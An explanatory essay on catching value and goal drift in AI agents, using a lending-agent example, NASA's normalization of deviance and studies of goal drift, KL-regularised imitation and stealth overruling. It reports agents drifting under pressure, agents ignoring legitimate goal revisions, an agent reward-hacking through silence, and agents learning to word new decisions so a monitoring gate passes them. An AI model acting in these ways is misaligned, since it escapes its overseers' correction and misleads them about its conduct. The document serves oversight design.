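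*3D GameDev Arena* (2026) shows that revision can easily look like drift. It tests coding agents that build browser games over hours of work and around a thousand model calls. It scores separately whether an agent follows its first plan and whether its work still serves the task, including changes approved along the way. On large tasks, one model's score for following the plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the work, while its score for serving the task stayed at 100%. Most of the unplanned work came from additions approved after the agent wrote its plan. None of the agents drifted from the task, but this one would have appeared to if its work had been compared only with its plan.

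There is no standard test for drift that a company could adopt. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several proposed measures and describes them all as early and non-standardized.

### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference is a record frozen at one date, and a moving reference is a record updated with recent decisions. An abrupt change in conduct shows up clearly against a fixed reference. If a faulty update makes the agent offer every café a loan with no repayments for eighteen months, both the first such loan and the hundredth will look unlike the record. The change is visible even if nobody foresaw the fault or wrote a rule against it, which is one of the best arguments for a novelty penalty.

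A moving reference also catches an abrupt change, but only briefly. Suppose the ratio of the weight an agent gives to fees to the weight it gives to repayment starts at 0, and the gate flags any decision whose ratio is more than 0.5 from the average of the previous ten. The ratio then jumps to 0.6 and stays there. If reviewers approve the flagged decisions and the bank adds them to the record, the first decision is 0.60 from the average, the second 0.54 and the third 0.48, so the gate flags the first two and passes the third.

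Now suppose the number rises by only 0.02 with each decision. The numbers for the previous ten decisions are then always between 0.02 and 0.20 below the new one, or 0.11 below on average.

| Decision | Distance from the starting point | Distance from the average of the previous ten |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 26th | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 100th | 2.00 | 0.11 |

With a limit of 0.5, a fixed reference raises a flag at the 26th decision, but the moving reference never does, even when the agent gives fees twice as much weight as repayment.

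A record that keeps all its old entries can still act as a moving reference. If the gate compares each new decision only with the closest stored one, the drifting agent is always 0.02 away from its last decision. If the gate instead uses the average of the whole record, and the record starts with 1,000 decisions at 0, the gate flags the 26th new decision, which is 0.51 from the average. Adjudon doesn't specify which comparison it uses, so its customers can't tell how much drift the score would miss.

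Cosine similarity makes small steps even harder to notice. If each decision's vector turns 2 degrees from the previous one, the similarity between the two is 0.9994. That lowers the weighted score from the earlier example by about 0.0002. After 45 such steps, the vector is at right angles to the first one and their similarity is 0.

A bank could look for drift by comparing batches of decisions instead of single ones. Suppose ordinary decisions scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the agent drifts by 0.001 per decision. No single decision would look odd. But the average of 100 decisions would differ from the average of the previous 100 by about 0.1, which is 3.5 times the standard deviation that chance alone would produce in that difference. The bank would then have to check whether the agent had changed or only the applicants had.

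### How NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls it "normalization of deviance" when the people who handle departures from a standard gradually come to see them as normal. Her main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. When gas first eroded a seal, engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate the erosion, and NASA kept flying.

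According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), that decision set a precedent. Engineers took later erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. The Board compares their "experience base" to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger deviation. In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, managers overruled them, and *Challenger* lifted off at 36°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

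After the accident, NASA adopted a rule much like a novelty penalty. It labelled anomalies "in-family" if they fell within past experience and "out-of-family" if they didn't, so that the unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Insulating foam had often come off the shuttle's fuel tank and damaged its heat-resistant tiles, so NASA came to treat foam strikes as in-family. In 2003, foam hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The damage destroyed the shuttle on re-entry and killed another crew of seven.

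Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why each step seemed reasonable at the time. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. Some warnings came from conditions so unusual that nobody expected them again, while others came so often that they seemed routine. The people who reviewed each launch beforehand could have stopped the process, but they relied on the same engineers' analyses and ratified them. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but found that the organization consistently followed its procedures.

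The Board's report doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. A moving standard also wasn't the only cause of the two accidents, since tight budgets and schedules contributed to both. At NASA, the amount of risk that people accepted changed, which is only one of the things that could change in an agent.

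Even so, the shuttle's history suggests that two easy remedies are not enough. Recording outcomes doesn't prevent drift if near misses count as successes. NASA knew how every flight had turned out, but it treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Comparing every flight with the original design would have flagged the first eroded seal and all the later ones, but it would also have flagged every other flight, because the shuttle was an experimental vehicle with anomalies on every mission. Managers would still have had to decide which flags to act on.

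### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have measured a similar process in AI agents, which they usually call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed the agent toward the other goal without ever instructing it to switch. The score for drift through actions is

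drift = share invested toward the goal without pressure − share invested toward the goal under pressure

or zero if the result is negative. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.20. The reference here is the same agent in a calm version of the simulation. It doesn't depend on the agent's own earlier decisions, so it can't move with them.

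When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models drifted most, scoring above 0.9. When the goal was low emissions, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent to pursue only its goal and ignore the other one reduced drift substantially. A person might also have moved away from the profit goal, since a fund manager who hears investors object to pollution could reasonably think their wishes matter. Whether this is drift or a sensible revision depends on what authority the emails had.

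Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the right purchases in all 240 runs, including those with 64 steps of profit-seeking before the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents usually drifted more through inaction, by failing to sell stocks they no longer had a reason to hold. A gate that scores each decision as the agent makes it would miss this drift, because an agent that simply keeps its stocks gives the gate no decision to score.

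To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler. A long message of one repeated token produced little drift, while a history in which the agent had repeatedly answered with nonsense produced more. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that explanation weren't statistically significant.

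Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Starting fresh, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. When models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in its direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, the effect of a drifted history depended heavily on the setting. Each trading result comes from ten runs, and stronger models have since replaced those tested.

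A drifted record can therefore do harm in two ways, because the gate compares new decisions with it and the agent may imitate it. *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that this can happen without retraining, through agents' shared memory.

Menon and colleagues also found agents that were too consistent. They had each model seek profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. These agents would have earned high resemblance scores by ignoring a legitimate revision.

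The values a model learned in training may affect which way it drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that they readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those values. Violations tended to increase over time, so an agent that passed a check on its first day could fail later.

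Drift in values can even make an agent look more ordinary. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents started with different written values, and some could rewrite them as they worked. Among those that could, performance differences between the starting values shrank roughly threefold. If their values were also converging, a gate that pooled decisions from all the agents would have rated each one less unusual as its values changed.

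Measured drift can be small. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) examined simulated people with assigned values and found that, by its strict measure, 1.9% of those played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B drifted. But it compared each simulated person's first two conversations with their whole history, including those two, so a late change would have had less effect on the result.

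### Different values behind the same decisions

So far, an agent's conduct has changed along with its values. But two agents with different values can make the same decisions in every familiar case. Suppose one lends to businesses with enough cash to last the year, and the other lends to businesses with revenue every month.

| Applicant | Lends if there is enough cash all year | Lends if there is revenue every month |
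|---|---|---|
| Sound café | lend | lend |
| Café that keeps closing and running out of cash | decline | decline |
| Oyster farm with ten years of sound accounts | lend | decline |
| Busy shop with heavy debts | decline | lend |

If the record contains only the two kinds of café, it supports both rules equally. An update could switch the agent from the first rule to the second without changing its resemblance scores. The difference would matter only when an oyster farmer or an indebted shopkeeper applied. If the bank has always declined seasonal businesses, the agent with the worse rule would then get the better score.

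### Why staying close to an imitator may constrain very little

Developers often train a model to imitate people and penalize an agent for its KL divergence from that model. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed that this penalty may fail to prevent actions those people would never take. The imitator must give some probability to any action its data don't rule out, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that. Suppose loan officers never cancel a debt, but the imitator can't be sure they never would, so it gives cancellation a 1% chance. An agent that cancels 1% of debts matches the imitator perfectly, although its KL divergence from the officers is infinite.

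The problem is most serious after an unprecedented event. One hypothesis about the officers is that they lend to applicants with sound accounts. Another is that they do this until the first oyster farm applies and approve everyone after that. Until an oyster farm applies, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the imitator can prefer the first only because it is simpler.

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues analyse measures a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the computer program needed to express it. Each extra bit halves the hypothesis's starting weight, so if the second hypothesis needs 10 more bits than the first, it starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. When the oyster farm applies, the agent can start approving everyone with a total divergence of only about 10 bits. The total stays low because each approval raises the weight the imitator gives the second hypothesis, and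 the imitator soon assigns a high probability to further approvals. Over 1,000 decisions, the divergence averages 0.01 bits per decision.

The proof of their main theorem uses the same idea. For every hypothesis the imitator considers, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event and then predicts reward-seeking behavior. The theorem is that, after any such event, some policy earns close to the highest possible reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays under a fixed limit. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward and the event. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how well the imitated people behaved.

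More training data helps only because more of the simplest events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. This raises the limit in the theorem, so developers may be able to allow the agent slightly more divergence before it could follow such a policy. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so in practice the extra protection is tiny.

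The theorem is worrying only if nearly maximal reward is bad, as when an agent could get it by tampering with how people measure its success. The agent must also be capable enough to find a policy that earns that much reward. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no real computer could run, so it identifies a risk but doesn't show how large that risk is for actual models.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation at 10 or 20 nats, a unit slightly larger than a bit. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which reliably earned half the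 maximum reward.

Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, after which more silence was likely under Mixtral too. A limit of 10 nats permits behaviour that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers would behave this way even that often. Another model judged Mixtral's own conversations better than the trained agent's about 85% of the time at the lower limit and 89% at the higher one. The experiment shows that switching to simple behaviour that people wouldn't choose can add little divergence. The theorem also requires that policies with nearly maximal reward usually be simple, which the experiment didn't test.

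A resemblance gate is safer in one respect, because it has no total allowance for the agent to use up. It would probably flag the first oyster farm loan simply because it was unfamiliar. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the café loans which rule the agent was following, and if the bank added the approval to its record, the next oyster farm loan would look more familiar.

### An imitator that asks for help

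Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any hypothesis that is still reasonably likely. Suppose three such hypotheses put the chance that an officer would approve a loan at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The chances of declining are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator approves with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.1, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

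If the true description of the officers is among the hypotheses, this imitator never makes an action more likely than the officers would, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the officers. The imitator also asks for help less and less often, although the total could still be large. For example, the proof allows a 1/√n chance of asking at the nth decision, which would mean about 200 requests in the first 10,000 decisions.

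Nobody had found a practical way to build such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their proposal. The proposal would also preserve the officers' habits. If the officers had never made a harvest loan, an agent held close to the pessimistic imitator might never make one without asking. This is reasonable where a mistake could be catastrophic, but it makes every correct departure from past practice depend on whoever answers the agent's request.

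### Making new decisions look old

If the bank trains or selects agents by how often their decisions pass the gate, it rewards them for making new decisions look familiar. In the weighted score, the oyster loan had a resemblance of 0.20 and a total of 0.66, below the threshold of 0.75. If the agent calls the farm "an established food business with ten years of accounts" and the loan's resemblance rises to 0.60, the total becomes 0.78 and the loan goes ahead.

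Everything in the new description is true, and the farmer gets a loan she deserves. But no loan officer learns that the bank has begun lending to oyster farms, and the same kind of wording could get a bad loan through. The better the agent is at wording descriptions this way, the less people can learn from its resemblance scores about what it is doing.

Critics have accused the US Supreme Court of something similar. Blackman (2010), in *Stealth Overruling & Much Ado About Dictum*, quotes an article from that year by the law professor Barry Friedman, who argues that justices sometimes strip a precedent of its force while claiming to respect it. Friedman calls this "stealth overruling" and thinks they do it to avoid the public reaction to openly overruling a precedent. His main example is *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which requires police to tell suspects their rights before questioning them.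 Later decisions weakened the ruling without overturning it, and Friedman argues that police and lower courts understood this much better than the public did.

The ABA Journal's *Dead Precedents* describes another example, from 2007. A 1968 case had allowed taxpayers to sue over spending by Congress, and a group wanted to sue over executive branch spending on religious initiatives. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion refused to extend the older case but said the Court was leaving it as it was. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but wanted the Court to either apply the precedent or repudiate it, and complained that the Court had beaten the precedent to a pulp and left it "technically alive".

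Re (2014), in *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court*, replies that narrowing a precedent is neither stealthy nor the same as overruling it. Courts often apply a precedent less broadly than its best reading supports, which can limit the harm from a mistake while disturbing less of the law than overruling would. Dissenting justices also draw public attention to the change. When the Court limited pay discrimination claims in 2007, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg read a forceful dissent aloud, the press reported it, and Congress changed the law two years later.

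In a review for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz finds a tension in Friedman's argument. Friedman says that lower courts understand exactly what the justices are doing, but also that the practice leaves them confused about the law. In *Stealth Reversals*, Hosie (2025) renews the accusation that the Court hides major changes behind an appearance of continuity.

Re's reply depends on dissenters who know the precedents and want to expose a weak distinction. When an agent writes its own case summary, nobody plays that role. A bank could have a second system argue, for a sample of approved loans, that each departs from past practice. It could also calculate resemblance from the original application and the loan's terms, so that the agent's wording doesn't affect the score.

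### Keeping a fixed and a moving reference

A fixed reference entrenches old practice, while a moving average of past decisions can miss gradual drift. Averaging over more decisions catches slower drift but also delays acceptance of a legitimate change. With drift of 0.02 per decision and a limit of 0.5, the average must cover at least 50 past decisions for the gate to flag the drift. With drift of 0.002, it must cover at least 500. But after the committee approves a jump of 0.6, the gate flags the next 2 decisions if it averages over 10, the next 9 if it averages over 50, and the next 84 if it averages over 500.

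Using both references gives the bank more information than either one alone.

| Compared with the fixed record | Compared with recent decisions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| close | close | ordinary practice |
| far | far | a sudden change or a new kind of case |
| far | close | gradual drift, or a revision that has taken hold |
| close | far | a return to old practice |

A loan officer can review a sudden change case by case. When decisions are far from the fixed record but close to recent ones, reviewers need to see how the agent's decisions have shifted over time, which a single loan file can't show. The credit committee should examine the whole series and either correct the agent or approve the new practice. If it approves the practice, it can add examples to the fixed record, each with a date and a reason, so that the gate stops flagging similar decisions.

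The committee could also drift, as NASA's reviewers did. If it accepts a change of 0.5 each time a flag appears, four approvals move the bank 2.0 from where it began, though none looks larger than the last. Each proposal should therefore show the distance from the original record as well as from the latest version. The committee would still have to judge whether the change is good, but it would be less likely to approve a large change without noticing.

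Two references also produce more flags, and neither would help with the two rules that agree about every café.

### Testing values on new cases

To tell those rules apart, the bank has to give the agent cases where they lead to different decisions. Waiting for real applicants is slow, because if only 1 application in 1,000 is such a case, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The bank could instead write 100 imaginary applications from seasonal businesses and indebted shops, and give them to the agent every month. The committee would decide in advance what its lending policy requires in each case, so the agent could pass with a good answer that nobody at the bank had given before.

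The test should use the agent as it runs in practice, including its memory of past work. The newer models in Menon and colleagues' study did well from a fresh start, but several failed when they were given a history in which an agent had already drifted from its goal. A bank that tested its agent only from a fresh start would have missed this. The wording of the instructions also matters, since GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when told explicitly that it had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

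Asking the agent about its goal is easier than scoring its decisions, but less reliable. Arike and colleagues found that the agents that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal, but in the later study, several models identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it. The bank should therefore score what the agent does with each application and treat its explanation as additional evidence.

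The bank could also keep a frozen copy of the original agent and give both versions the same new applications, much as Arike and colleagues compared runs with and without pressure. Unlike a frozen record, the copy can respond to a kind of business the bank has never seen. If the current agent declines the oyster farm and the copy approves it, something has changed. The copy may be wrong, so the committee still has to decide which answer is better, but it can do so before a real farmer applies.

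These tests are inexpensive, and a wrong answer to an imaginary application harms nobody. Their main weakness is that somebody has to think of the cases, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns events that have never happened. An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. The bank can reduce that risk by basing its imaginary applications on real files, including their missing pages and untidy accounts.
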